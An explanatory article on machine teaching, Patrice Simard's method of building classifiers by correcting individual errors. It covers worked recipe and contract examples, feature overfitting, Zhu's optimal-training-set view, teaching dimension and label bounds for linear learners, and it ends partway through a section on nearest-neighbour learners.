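# Machine teaching: training a model by pointing out its individual errors

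## What machine teaching is and where it came from

Machine teaching is a way of training a machine-learning model by correcting its individual errors. A person inspects the model's outputs, points out errors, supplies the right answers and often the reasons for them, then retrains the model and checks its outputs again. Patrice Simard, an engineer, started the work at Microsoft Research around 2012. He and his colleagues intended it for people who know their own subject well but know little about machine learning.

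Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019) give a small example in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*. Someone wants a model that separates sports news from other news, but she has no sorted articles or rules to start from. She searches a large collection for articles that mention the footballer Lionel Messi, reads a few and marks each one as sports or not. The system trains a model on those marks, and she compares the model's predictions with them. If the model classes a match report as "not sports", she has already marked the right answer, so she adds the reason by defining a property called "soccer", which an article has if it contains that word. The system retrains, and the predictions now agree with her marks. That agreement covers only the articles she marked. The "soccer" property doesn't help with a report on a tennis final that never uses the word, and if the model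 gets tennis wrong, she still has to find the mistake.

The person in this exchange is the teacher, and the learner is the learning algorithm together with the model it produces. The teacher wants to convey a concept, which Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, define as a mapping from any example to a value. For the concept of sports news, the value is "is" or "is not". The concept of an address maps a document to the stretches of text that hold the street, the postcode and so on. A label is the value that the teacher assigns to one example. A feature is a measurable property of an example that the learner may use, such as whether the word "soccer" occurs in it. Simard and colleagues treat a feature as a concept whose value is a number, so a model trained for one concept can serve as a feature for another. For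 example, a teacher with working tennis and soccer models can build a sports model on top of them, which Simard and colleagues call decomposition.

Machine teaching uses labels as well as reasons because the teacher cannot write down her own rule in full. Simard and colleagues point out that people who knew exactly how they recognised a recipe or a sports report could program the rule directly and would not need machine learning. Teachers can judge a case when they see it and can usually name some of what matters, and machine teaching uses both abilities.

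A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all functions it could end up with. To explain why it matters, Simard, in an interview with Microsoft Research (2019), imagined teaching someone to choose a car by pointing at good and bad cars in a car park. The pupil concludes that a good car is one whose licence plate has an even second digit, a rule that may fit every car in the lesson. With ten labelled cars, split evenly between good and bad, an irrelevant yes-or-no property has about one chance in a thousand of matching every label, so a learner with several thousand such properties will probably find a few that fit. Simard says that people teaching each other would instead say to look at the price, the crash tests and the fuel consumption. If the hypothesis space holds only functions of those properties, a few labelled cars can be enough to find the right function.

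The hypothesis space must still contain the right function. A teacher who forgets to include reliability as a feature makes the search easier but may make the correct answer unreachable. Simard and colleagues therefore propose that the teacher start with few features and expand the hypothesis space by adding more only when the existing ones prove insufficient.

### Improving the teacher instead of the learner

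The central proposal of the 2017 position paper is to divide the field into machine learning research and machine teaching research. Simard and colleagues define the aim of the first as "making the learner better by improving ML algorithms" and the aim of the second as "making the teacher more productive at building machine learning models". They chose these definitions to minimise overlap, but they admit that some work belongs to both fields. Curriculum learning, for example, in which a learner receives its examples in a planned order, concerns both the algorithm and the teacher's behaviour.

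A researcher in machine learning typically takes a labelled data set as given and asks how accurate a model can become. For machine teaching, Simard and colleagues want to measure performance relative to how long the teacher worked, whether anyone can interpret the model afterwards, and whether a second person can take over. They compare the learning algorithm to a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a particular machine. Programmers rarely think about the compiler, and a teacher should not have to think about the algorithm either. They acknowledge that an expert who tunes the training for a particular system will always get better performance than a generic procedure with no settings.

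Simard and colleagues' argument for expecting much from the analogy with programming rests on an anecdote. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could program the game Tetris, and whether they could do it in a month. Everyone said yes to the first question, and answers to the second ranged from "I think so" to surprise that it would take more than two days. They then asked a handful of machine-learning experts whether they could, within a month, teach a machine to recognise kitchen utensils as well as they could. Most were unsure. Simard and colleagues attribute the programmers' confidence to decomposition, since a programmer splits Tetris into small modules and knows roughly how long each will take. That is plausible, but Tetris also has complete rules that a programmer can look up, whereas nobody has a complete specification of what counts as a ladle, and splitting the problem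 into parts does not supply one.

### The process they reacted against

Simard and colleagues describe how a product group usually builds a model. The person who owns the problem collects data, writes guidelines for labelling it and sends most of it, perhaps 50,000 examples, to hired labellers. When the labels come back, the owner may discover that the guidelines were wrong or the examples unsuitable, and have to start again. A machine-learning expert then chooses the algorithm and its settings. Engineers write features, train a model and try it on a fraction of the real traffic. If it does badly, the group repeats the whole process, which takes weeks each time.

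Random sampling requires especially many labels when a concept is rare. *ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper on one of the group's tools, gives the example of finding book reviews on the web. If one page in ten thousand is a book review and a good model needs about a thousand of them, a team that samples pages at random has to label about ten million pages. Teams avoid this by choosing a biased sample, but choosing one that still produces a model suited to the whole web is hard for an expert.

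Slow passes also lead teams to label in large batches, so changing the definition of a class later can make much of the labelled data wrong. For example, the first model may class many magazine reviews as book reviews, and the owner may then decide that magazine reviews ought to count. With ICE, Simard and colleagues tried to cut the loop to seconds and let one person do all of it, labelling, retraining, looking at the errors and revising the definition along the way.

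Simard finds hired labelling ironic. He told Microsoft Research that the labellers' guidelines already contain the knowledge the model needs, such as the rule that a page is a cooking recipe because it has a list of ingredients. The labellers apply that rule to give thousands of separate yes-or-no answers, and an algorithm is then used to try to recover the rule from those answers. In his example, the deployed model then confuses cooking recipes with mathematical "numerical recipes", and the process starts again.

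The other complaint is that models are hard to maintain. At a Microsoft conference in 2016, an audience member was asked for her worst nightmare. She described a good model that needed a small change but that nobody could rebuild, because the data or the person responsible was gone. She said she had seen this hundreds of times at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Simard calls models "ML litter" when they keep running after everyone who understood them has left, and nobody dares to switch them off in case another model depends on them.

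These complaints come from people proposing an alternative, and their figure of 50,000 labels is an illustration rather than a survey result. The complaints also do not extend to every field. The 2017 paper recommends powerful algorithms and hardware where labelled data is abundant or practically unlimited, as in speech recognition, genomics and click prediction. Machine teaching is for problems with plenty of raw data, few labels and somebody who understands the subject, such as a paralegal who needs a one-off assistant to sift hundreds of thousands of briefs.

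### Simard's group, 2012 to the present

Simard had worked at the centre of the field he was criticising. After his doctorate, he spent eight years at Bell Labs in a group that included Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Vladimir Vapnik and Léon Bottou. He joined Microsoft around 1999 and moved between research and product work, including a period in its advertising business. According to Microsoft's 2019 feature article *Machine teaching*, he was struck that nearly all the papers at machine-learning conferences tried to improve algorithms on carefully prepared benchmarks. In a 2019 interview, he said the machine teaching effort had begun about seven years earlier; according to the feature article, the company first explored the idea "nearly a decade" before. He chose the research division because he feared that a product group would demand results too soon.

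The ICE paper followed in 2014. Microsoft's *Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL)* (2015) describes a tool with almost the same functions under another name. By the time of the position paper, Simard and his ten co-authors could cite two uses inside the company. Bing Local ran models that extract facts from web pages, and LUIS let developers build programs that understand short commands and questions. Riham Mansour, who led LUIS's engineering, said in the feature article that a customer could provide four or five examples of a question about billing, along with the keywords that matter, and leave the rest to the service. The article names UPS and Telefónica among the companies that used LUIS, but gives no figures for how well their models worked.

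In 2019 Simard's team moved from the research division to the product division that makes Microsoft Office. In an interview at the time, he said that nobody really questioned the value of the work any more, but that he lost sleep worrying that he might be leading people in the wrong direction. He wanted an approach between the expert systems of thirty years earlier, which he called all features and no labels, and deep learning, which he called nearly all labels and no features.

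Simard left Microsoft after the company decided to commit further to deep learning, GeekWire (2021) reports, and in November 2020 he founded a startup called Intelus, with Mansour among the co-founders. A year later Intelus had about fifteen people, seven of them full-time employees, and Simard was funding it himself. It released a public test version of Duet, a tool for teaching models to classify text and extract data from it without writing code. There is little information about the company after that. The *Duet* listing on the software review site G2 carries a notice that nobody has managed the profile for over a year, which suggests neglect but does not show that the firm closed.

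Some of his former colleagues continued the work at Microsoft Research. *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models* (Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from text to images. *Interactive machine teaching* (Ramos, Meek and colleagues, including Simard) restated the approach around the human ability to teach and listed six open research problems.

Microsoft also kept using the phrase in its marketing. In September 2020 a company representative told Redmond Magazine (2020) that SharePoint Syntex, a product for processing business documents, was bringing machine teaching to market "for the first time". But a year earlier the company had described LUIS as one of its first products to use the idea. Microsoft later renamed the product Microsoft Syntex, and TechRepublic's *An Introduction to Microsoft Syntex* describes custom models that a user still trains by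 a "teaching method", labelling existing documents to identify their key elements. It is unclear how much of this came from Simard's group.

### Three uses of one name

Simard's machine teaching is the interactive practice described so far, in which a person who need not understand the algorithm corrects and explains until the model is good enough. Xiaojin Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses the same name for a mathematical problem. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a teacher who already knows the target model and designs the best training set for leading a given learner to it. Bonsai, a startup whose purchase Microsoft (2018) announced, used the name for a way of training industrial control systems, in which an engineer writes a lesson plan and the learner then trains by trial and error in a simulator.

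Microsoft shut down Bonsai's version, according to Greener in *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects*. The other two meanings remain easy to confuse. *Know Thy Student* (2022) cites both Simard's position paper and Zhu's work as sources for the problem of optimal training sets, but the position paper does not pose that problem. Wall and colleagues had already warned that the two definitions address different problems, since Zhu's requires no human in the loop.

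### How much access a teacher needs

A teacher can point out errors in a black-box model, one whose inputs and outputs she can see but whose inner workings she cannot. Anyone who sees a page of numerical recipes filed under cooking can say that the label is wrong and what it should have been. For the correction to have any effect, someone must also be able to add the example to the training data and retrain the model.

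In Simard's full method, the teacher needs no knowledge of the algorithm, but she does more than label examples. She adds features, which change the information the learner receives about every example, and sub-concepts, which are further models with their own labels and features. Simard and colleagues therefore require the system's feature language to be rich enough to express any meaningful distinction the teacher can draw. Each added feature must enlarge the set of functions the learner can produce, and the algorithm must come closer to the best available function as labels accumulate. Zhu and colleagues, who treat teaching mathematically, likewise say that people can teach with features and rules as well as labelled examples, provided the algorithm can accept them.

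If a system is a pure black box that takes only labels, the teacher can't tell it why it misclassified an example. A teacher may know that a page of numerical recipes is not a cooking recipe because it has no list of ingredients, but can only label it "not a recipe." The learner then has to work out the reason from the examples alone, and may find some other rule that happens to fit them.

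## How one error is found, diagnosed and repaired

Algorithm 1 in Microsoft's 2017 position paper is a short procedure for teaching a model. The teacher alternates between looking for new mistakes and repairing what she has already taught. She looks for mistakes while the learner can fit every labelled example, and switches to repairs when it no longer can.

The teacher looks for test errors, which are wrong outputs on examples outside the training set. She explores a large pool of unlabelled examples, filtering them with searches and the current model's predictions. When she finds an error, she adds the example to the training set with the right label, and the system retrains. If the new model reproduces all her labels, she looks for another error, unless the model already meets her standard.

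If the new model's prediction differs from one of the teacher's labels, she has a training error. She first checks for wrong labels and corrects any she finds. If every label is right, the learner may have feature blindness, which means that none of its features distinguishes examples that she can tell apart. She can then add or edit a feature, teach a sub-concept, or change the schema, which is the set of stated relations between concepts, such as "tennis is a sport". The learner may instead have the right features but be unable to combine them, as when a simple linear model has to detect that exactly one of two features is present. Teaching a sub-concept can repair that too. When the training errors are gone, she resumes the search.

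### Why the two kinds of error need different repairs

In their 2014 paper on the tool ICE, Simard and colleagues advised teachers to compare training errors with test errors. They wrote that training errors often reveal a missing feature, while test errors often suggest that an area needs more labels. Meek (2016) explained why in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*.

A test error alone doesn't reveal its cause. The learner may have had no similar example to learn from, or its features may be unable to express the difference between recipes and other pages. Adding the example to the training set and retraining shows which is the case. If the new model gets this example and all the others right, only a label was missing, and the error is already repaired. Meek calls such an error a boundary error. If the learner still can't fit all the examples, more labels of the same kind won't help,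 because the correct label is already in the training set.

A learner can fail to fit its examples because a label is wrong, because its features or functions cannot express the concept, or because it did not find a function that would have worked. Meek eliminates the last cause by requiring a consistent learner, one that fits all the labelled examples whenever some function it can represent does. He proves that plain logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, is consistent in this sense. A learner that copies the label of the most similar labelled example is also consistent.

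Many practical learners are not consistent. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, because it tends to reduce errors on new examples. A penalised model may get a correctly labelled training example wrong even though a perfect fit exists, and a teacher who sees that error may add a feature she doesn't need. Simard and colleagues argue in the position paper that their process makes traditional regularisation unnecessary, because the teacher adds features only when needed. Yet ICE chose regularisation settings automatically, and the classifiers in its published experiments used them. Meek suggests retraining with different penalties, which can show whether the penalty caused the error.

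With a consistent learner, a training error can come only from a wrong label or a missing feature. Meek gives the case of two examples, one labelled 1 and the other 0, that the learner cannot separate. Perhaps both should be labelled 1, or perhaps the examples really differ and the learner has no feature for the difference. The data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine the cause and the teacher has to look. To save her from rereading every example, Meek proposes showing her an "invalidation set", the smallest group of labelled examples that the learner cannot fit. For a learner that copies the label of the nearest example, this is two examples with identical features and different labels.

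### A recipe classifier over three rounds

Suppose a teacher is building a classifier for cooking recipes. Her learner gives each feature a weight, adds the weights of the features a page has, and accepts the page if the total passes a threshold. Her first two features are whether the page contains "recipe" or "recipes" and whether it contains any ingredient from a short list, such as flour, eggs and chicken. The insect recipes and numerical recipes below are Simard's examples, while the other pages and all the feature values are hypothetical.

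| Page | Word "recipe" | Listed ingredient | Measurement word (from round two) | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | yes | yes | yes | recipe |
| Soup | no | yes | yes | recipe |
| Election report | no | no | no | not a recipe |
| Fried crickets | yes | no | yes | recipe |
| Numerical recipes | yes | no | no | not a recipe |
| Goat stew | no | no | yes | not a recipe, later corrected to recipe |
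| Ceviche | no | no | yes | recipe |

After the first three pages, the model accepts any page with a listed ingredient. The teacher then searches the pool for "source of proteins", a query that Simard and colleagues suggest could lead someone to insect recipes. She finds a page on frying crickets with lime and chilli. The model rejects it because it contains the word "recipe" but no listed ingredient. She labels it a recipe and adds it to the training set. The retrained model accepts any page that has either the word "recipe" or a listed ingredient, which fits all four labels. The repair needed no new feature, but it also makes the model accept every other page that has the word "recipe" and no listed ingredient, whether or not it is about crickets.

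In the second round, she finds a page about numerical recipes that the model classifies as a recipe. She labels it "not a recipe" and adds it to the training set. The learner can't fit both this label and the cricket page's label, because the two pages have the same feature values and any function of those features must give them the same answer. She rereads the two pages, finds both labels correct and concludes that the learner has feature blindness.

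She could add "crickets" to the list of ingredients, which would separate these two pages but would not help with the next unfamiliar food. *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification* (Jandot, Simard and colleagues, 2016) recommends a broader repair. If the learner has no feature for "piano", the teacher can add a list of musical instruments. One participant in the ICE experiments made lists of ingredients, utensils and measurements for a cooking classifier. The teacher here adds a list of measurement words such as "gram", "cup" and "teaspoon". Some of these words appear on the cricket page and none on the numerical page, so the learner can fit all five labels again.

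Later she skims a page that opens with a long story about the writer's grandmother and marks it "not a recipe", missing the goat stew recipe further down. The page has measurement words but neither of the other features. No other labelled page has that combination, so the learner can fit the wrong label by requiring at least two of the three features, and no training error appears.

She discovers the mistake in the third round, when she searches for Peruvian dishes and finds a ceviche page with the same feature values as the stew page. The model rejects the ceviche page. She labels it a recipe, and the learner cannot fit both labels. When she rereads the two pages this time, she notices the stew recipe and corrects the old label. The retrained model accepts any page with a measurement word, which fits all seven labels.

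If she had mistaken the conflict for feature blindness, she might have added a feature for the word "grandmother". The learner would then have fitted every label, including the wrong one, and might have started to reject other recipes that begin with family stories. Each new feature gives the learner another way to fit a bad label, so it makes sense to check the labels before adding features.

Simard and colleagues expect teachers to make mistakes in features and schemas as well as labels. By contrast, an early version of Discriminative Feature Feedback, a mathematical model of learning from more than labels, required the human's feedback to always follow its protocol. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) aims to remove this limitation.

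In Algorithm 1, the teacher adds a feature only when a training error requires one. *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (Meek, Simard and Zhu, 2016) calls this error-driven featuring and compares it with letting her add features whenever she likes. A perfect teacher would have no reason to accept the restriction, but it helps protect a fallible one from adding poor features. With the learner that copies the label of its nearest example, a single bad feature can increase the number of labels she needs without limit, while with a linear learner the increase is limited. The drawback is that once the features are sufficient, she can't add a better one, even if it would let her finish with fewer labels.

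In the ICE experiments, building the cooking classifier took just under seven hours, 767 labels and 68 features. When Simard and colleagues set it so that 80% of the pages it accepted were about cooking, it found 90% of the cooking pages, compared with 93% for a conventional model trained on 330,398 labels. Cooking was the most successful of the three topics. The mathematics classifier found 31% of its pages, compared with 50% for the conventional model, and the video-games classifier found 43%, compared with 82%. The participants belonged to the team that built the tool.

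### What the loop requires

Simard told Microsoft Research in 2019 that machine teaching needs three things. The first is a learning algorithm that finds a function fitting the labels if its hypothesis space contains one. This is Meek's definition of consistency. The position paper's consistency requirement covers only what happens as labels accumulate. An algorithm could meet that requirement in the long run and still get one label wrong when it has only forty, so the teacher could not rely on the diagnosis.

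Simard calls his second requirement "teaching completeness". The teacher needs both a feature language that can express any distinction she draws and a way to combine features and sub-concepts until the hypothesis space contains the function she wants. According to the position paper, the tool's designers are responsible for this. A tool that only counts single words doesn't meet the requirement. As Jandot and colleagues point out, "social security in media" and "security in social media" contain the same words, so a teacher using such a tool couldn't express the difference she sees between them.

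Word lists can also match the wrong sense of a word. A list of months that includes "May" matches "May I help you", so Jandot and colleagues built features that use the surrounding words to classify "may" as a month or not. Designers should still limit what teachers can write as a feature. Teachers who can write any program can express every distinction, but Simard and colleagues warn that they would then have to become engineers.

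The loop also needs a large and varied pool of unlabelled examples. In Simard's example, the teacher of a gardening classifier decides that botanical gardens are entertainment and should not count as gardening. She needs a sub-concept for botanical gardens, so she has to find examples of them. She can search for pages that one classifier scores high and another scores low, but only if the pool contains such pages. The pool need not match the proportions of pages the model will meet in use, but it must include every important kind. If it had no insect recipes, the search for "source of proteins" would have found none, and the teacher would have had no sign that anything was missing.

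Some examples have no clear label. A memoir may describe how the writer's father made soup, with most of the ingredients but no quantities, and the teacher may label one such page a recipe and a nearly identical page not a recipe. The learner can't fit both labels, and adding a feature won't help because the teacher has no real distinction to express. Simard and colleagues let her mark such cases "don't care", which keeps her from using labels and features on them and preserves the assumption that some function can fit the rest. They also allow an "undecided" label for cases she wants to postpone while she is still revising her idea of the concept.

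Neither label teaches the model how to classify such pages, which it will still accept or reject in use. If a teacher marks pages "don't care" because they are difficult, when she could have decided them with more thought, she will remove her training errors but the model will still make mistakes on similar pages.

### Finding errors and knowing when to stop

Algorithm 1 ends when the model meets a quality criterion, but Simard and colleagues do not specify one. They describe the evaluation as difficult and beyond the scope of their paper, and suggest that a teacher could pause after a set amount of time. In the earlier version by Jandot and colleagues, teaching stops when the difference between learner and teacher falls below a small number, but the teacher could measure that difference only by labelling pages she has not yet looked at.

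The teacher found the pages she labelled by searching for mistakes, so the share of errors among them may be quite different from the share in use. ICE set some of the labelled pages aside as a test set and displayed the model's results on them, but those pages also came from the teacher's searches and the system's selections. She can also spoil a test set by changing the model in response to its results. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, warn that a validation set used this way becomes in effect another training set.

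She can avoid both problems by labelling a random sample and keeping it out of the teaching loop, provided the concept is common enough. Cooking pages made up 8% of the ICE collection, so a thousand random pages would include about 80. Book reviews are so rare on the web that a thousand random pages will probably include none.

The position paper also leaves open how to find test errors efficiently. When the errors lie in a rare group, such as insect recipes, Simard and colleagues expect little from random sampling or uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples the model is least sure about. They prefer to combine a search by meaning with the model's scores, for example by looking for pages that match "nutrition proteins" but that the classifier rates as unlikely to be recipes.

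Such a search depends on the teacher thinking of the query. Three years earlier, in the ICE paper, Simard and colleagues had worried that a teacher relying on her own searches might forget whole types of ethnic recipes. They had the system select pages too, so that she only needed to recognise a recipe. Their video-games classifier still missed pages about "clans" because its teacher did not know that the word can mean a group of players.

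### Whether the teacher's features can over-train the model

A model is over-trained, or overfitted, when it has learned patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. In the position paper, Simard and colleagues call features that the teacher selects "immune to over-training because they are created independently of the training set". In their example, a teacher prefers a feature for the word "recipe" to one for "the", even though "the" might give better results on the labelled pages. She knows roughly how both words behave on pages she has not labelled. An automatic method that looks only at the training set might choose "the".

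The argument works for a teacher who writes her list of ingredients before she studies the labelled pages or the model's results on them, because accidents in those pages can't then influence her choice. But writing the list first protects only the choice of features. The learner sets the weights from the labels, so with enough features it can still find coincidences like the licence plates in Simard's car park. The risk is much smaller for a teacher with a few dozen features, mainly because she has so few.

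Her choice is not independent under Algorithm 1 either, because she adds features after looking at training errors. The teacher of the recipe classifier, for example, thought of measurement words while comparing the cricket page with the numerical one. Jandot and colleagues, who worked the same way, made the milder claim that such features are "not likely" to cause over-training because the teacher adds them only when necessary.

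Their experiment gives this some support. They built 27 word lists for recognising health pages in 2.4 hours and 24 for music pages in 1.7 hours, then tested models on 140,839 other pages. A model using the context-sensitive version of the lists ranked a random health page above a random non-health page 95.1% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a model that used individual words as features. For music, the figures were 96.7% and 95.3%. Plain lists did worse than individual words on both topics, at 86.4% and 94.1%. For this comparison, Jandot and colleagues trained all the models on a separate set of 300 pages. That was a fair way to compare features, but it largely removed the double use of data in the loop, where the same pages are used to find features and then to set their weights.

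Daee and colleagues measured the harm that double use can do. They asked 48 students and researchers to rate, on a slider from 0 to 1, how relevant each of 70 keywords was to predicting the star ratings of kitchen products on Amazon, and analysed the answers of 45. For 23 of them the sliders started at 0, and for the other 22 they started at the model's estimates, computed from 500 training reviews. Seeing the estimates seems to have moved people's ratings towards them. The model's estimate for "heavy" was 0.20, and the people who saw it gave the word 0.36 on average, compared with 0.52 in the other group.

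Suppose the model shows an estimate of 0.89 for the word "best" and a participant answers 0.90. She has added almost no information, but a system that treats her answer as independent evidence will combine the two numbers and arrive at about 0.99. Daee and colleagues instead calculated what she must have already known to move from 0.89 to 0.90, and updated the model with only that. In the group that saw the estimates, the average squared error on new reviews was 1.835 without feedback, 1.744 with the raw answers and 1.705 with the corrected ones. The correction helped for all 22 people. Counting the model's estimates twice therefore lost about 30% of the improvement that the corrected answers gave.

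Those participants judged keywords from a fixed list. A machine teacher has more freedom because she invents features in response to particular errors, and Daee and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as the feedback gets richer. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) reports a less favourable result from human experiments and simulations. When people interactively selected features for a sentiment classifier, their changes on average failed to improve it, and overfitting may have made it worse on new texts. *Orbit* (2024), a paper on ranking systems, describes the pitfall as over-generalising from a single observation.

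The "immune" claim is therefore too strong for the procedure the same paper recommends. It fails most clearly when a teacher tries several features and keeps the one that best removes the errors she has seen. She can reduce the risk by choosing a feature for its meaning and then testing it on pages other than those that suggested it. After adding measurement words, for instance, she could search for non-recipe pages that contain them, such as the dosage instructions for a cough syrup. The model from the third round accepts any page with the word "teaspoon", so it would wrongly accept those instructions, and they would become her next test error.

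## How many corrections a concept needs

The recipe teacher in the previous section gave seven labels and three features. She needed only one feature, the list of measurement words, and two labels, one for a page that has such a word and one for a page that has none. A linear learner would then have accepted every page with a measurement word, which is the rule she reached anyway. She could not have known that when she started, but theorists usually imagine a teacher who does, because the smallest number of labels that could work is a useful benchmark for real teaching.

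### Choosing examples for a known target

In the setting that Zhu and colleagues describe, the teacher, who may be a person or a program, knows both the target model and the learner's algorithm. She looks for the smallest training set from which that algorithm will produce the target. One version of the problem is to choose a training set D that minimises

(distance between the target and the model the learner produces from D) + η × (number of examples in D)

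where η is the price she puts on each example. To evaluate any candidate D, she has to work out what the learner would do with it.

Zhu and colleagues begin with a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above it are labeled 1, and the rest 0. After n random examples, the threshold could still be anywhere in a gap of about 1/n, so locating it to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 examples. A learner that chooses which numbers to ask about can halve the gap with each question, so it needs about ten. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples at any precision, one just below it and one just above.

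Two examples are also enough to teach a linear boundary in any number of dimensions, if the learner always picks the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Suppose the target is the line x + y = 1, and the teacher shows the point (0, 0) with label 0 and the point (1, 1) with label 1. Many lines separate these points, but the one farthest from both is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them, which is x + y = 1. In a hundred dimensions, the teacher would likewise choose two points that are mirror images across the target boundary.

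With random examples, the number needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the functions in a hypothesis space can label in every possible way. For linear boundaries in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d + 1, so more dimensions require more examples.

The two-point lesson depends on knowing the algorithm. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a line through the origin, such as y = 2x. Ordinary least squares recovers the line from the single example x = 1, y = 2. Ridge regression, which penalises steep slopes, would estimate a slope of only 1.33 from that example with a penalty weight of 0.5. The teacher can still teach the correct slope with one example, but she has to give a false value, y = 3. If she doesn't know the weight, she cannot be sure of teaching the slope exactly with any finite training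 set, though she may be able to estimate the weight by asking the learner for predictions. The teacher of a black-box model faces a similar problem.

Teaching can be useful even when the teacher already knows the target concept. Zhu and colleagues point out that she may know the concept's value on every example and still, like Simard's teacher, be unable to write it down as a model.

### Teaching dimension

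A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the concept that needs the most examples. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) credits this definition to Goldman and Kearns, who published it in 1995.

The teaching dimension depends on the hardest concept in a class, so it can be very large even when the class is simple. Suppose a collection of 1,000 pages contains at most one recipe. If there is a recipe, the teacher only has to label that page. If there is none, she has to label all 1,000, since any page she leaves out could be a recipe. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, although the VC dimension is only 1.

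A learner that assumed there was no recipe until it received one would avoid this problem. Theorists have looked for ways to allow sensible conventions like this while preventing the teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code. In no-clash teaching, the teacher assigns each concept a set of labelled examples so that, for any two concepts, at least one doesn't fit the other's examples. For the 1,000 pages, the teacher can assign no examples to "no recipe" and one positive example to each other concept, so the no-clash dimension is 1.

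Whether the no-clash dimension can exceed the VC dimension has been an open question. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) claims to prove that it cannot when the class is finite. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026), which came out seven months later, still seems to treat the question as open.

### Counting features as well as labels

Teaching dimension is defined for a fixed hypothesis space, but a machine teacher expands that space by adding features, so Meek and colleagues count both features and labels. They call a feature set sufficient if some training set would lead the learner to exactly the right concept. An invalidation set is a group of labelled examples that the learner cannot fit with its present features. If the learner is consistent and the labels are correct, such a set proves that the features are insufficient.

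Both teaching protocols start with no features and no labels, retrain the model after every addition, and stop when the model is right on every example in the pool. Under the error-driven protocol, which Algorithm 1 follows, the teacher adds features only after a training error and keeps adding them until the model fits all her labels. Under the open protocol, she may add a feature at any step. She can add some features only after others. For example, she can't add a rectangle's area until she has added its length and width.

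Suppose an office wants to find contracts that exactly one of the two parties has signed. Feature A is 1 if the first party has signed, and feature B is 1 if the second has. A contract of type 10 has only the first party's signature. The concept is exclusive or (XOR). The linear learner works like the one in the recipe example, but it rejects every contract if it cannot fit the labels. The table follows the error-driven protocol.

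| Label added | Features before | Conflict | Feature added | Types still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 is 0 | none | none | none | 10 and 01 |
| 10 is 1 | none | 00 and 10 look the same | A | 01 and 11 |
| 01 is 1 | A | 00 and 01 look the same | B | 11 |
| 11 is 0 | A and B | no weights fit all four labels | "A and B" | none |

Without features, the learner must give every contract the same answer, so the second label produces a training error. Adding feature A removes the error, but the resulting model doesn't use the second party's signature. The third label shows this problem, and after the teacher adds feature B, the model accepts any contract with at least one signature.

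The fourth label creates a different kind of conflict, because the learner can now tell all four types of contract apart. To reject 00, the threshold must be at least zero. To accept 10 and 01, the weights of A and B must each exceed the threshold. Their sum then exceeds it too, so the learner also accepts 11. Adding the feature "A and B", which is 1 only when both parties have signed, resolves the conflict. The learner can give A and B a weight of 1 each, give "A and B" a weight of −2 and accept any total above one half.

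The teacher has used four labels and three features. If the office has 10,000 contracts, those four labels determine the learner's answer for every one, because it gives the same answer to any two contracts with the same signatures. She could have used only two labels by adding the feature "exactly one party has signed", but that feature is the whole concept she is teaching.

### The limits for a linear learner

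Meek and colleagues prove three upper limits on the number of labels an ideal teacher needs to teach a linear learner with a feature set F of size |F|.

If F is sufficient, |F| + 1 labels are enough to specify the concept. With two features, each example is a point on a sheet of paper. If one rubber band encloses all the positive examples and another encloses all the negative ones, the maximum-margin boundary runs midway between the bands where they are closest. The closest points are either two corners, which take two labels to establish, or a corner and a point on an edge, which take three. Each extra feature adds a dimension and can require one more label. The contract learner ends with three features, so it needs at most four labels. It needs all four because, with any smaller selection, the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies at least one type.

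Zhu's teacher needed only two examples in any number of dimensions because she could place them anywhere. Meek and colleagues' teacher has to choose from a finite pool of real examples, which may not include two directly opposite each other across the boundary. She can't always create such a pair, because a document, for example, can't contain half a word.

Meek and colleagues state this limit for any consistent linear learner, but their proof uses the maximum-margin boundary, and the limit can fail for other linear learners. Suppose the examples lie on a circle and are all negative. A learner could fit every label it has and still draw a line that cuts off one unlabelled example as positive, so the teacher might have to label them all.

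If the feature set F is insufficient, |F| + 2 labels are enough to show it. With one feature, a linear learner can only choose a cut-off, so it cannot fit three labels in which a positive example lies between two negative ones. The contract example, with features A and B, took four labels.

Under the error-driven protocol, the teacher needs at most 2(|F| + 1) labels if she could not remove any feature from F and still teach the concept. Before she adds the last feature, |F| + 1 labels are enough to show that the |F| − 1 features she has are insufficient. The same labels also rule out the smaller feature sets she uses on the way. A linear learner can ignore a feature by giving it a weight of zero, so if the larger set cannot fit the labels, the smaller ones cannot either. She can therefore give these |F| + 1 labels at the start, add the features one by one, and then use up to |F| + 1 more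 labels to specify the concept.

This limit is eight for the contract example, but the example took only four labels because the ones that exposed the missing features also specified the concept. Under the open protocol, the teacher doesn't have to prove that each feature is necessary, so the limit is |F| + 1. The error-driven restriction therefore at most doubles the limit.

The ICE cooking classifier had 68 features and took 767 labels. The error-driven limit for that many features is 138 labels. The comparison is loose because the classifier still made errors and its features may not have been sufficient.

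### Why one bad feature can cost a thousand labels

A nearest-neighbour learner copies the label of the most similar labelled example. Two labels are enough to show that its feature set is insufficient, but the number of labels it needs to specify a concept has no limit like |F| + 1, where |F| is the number of features.

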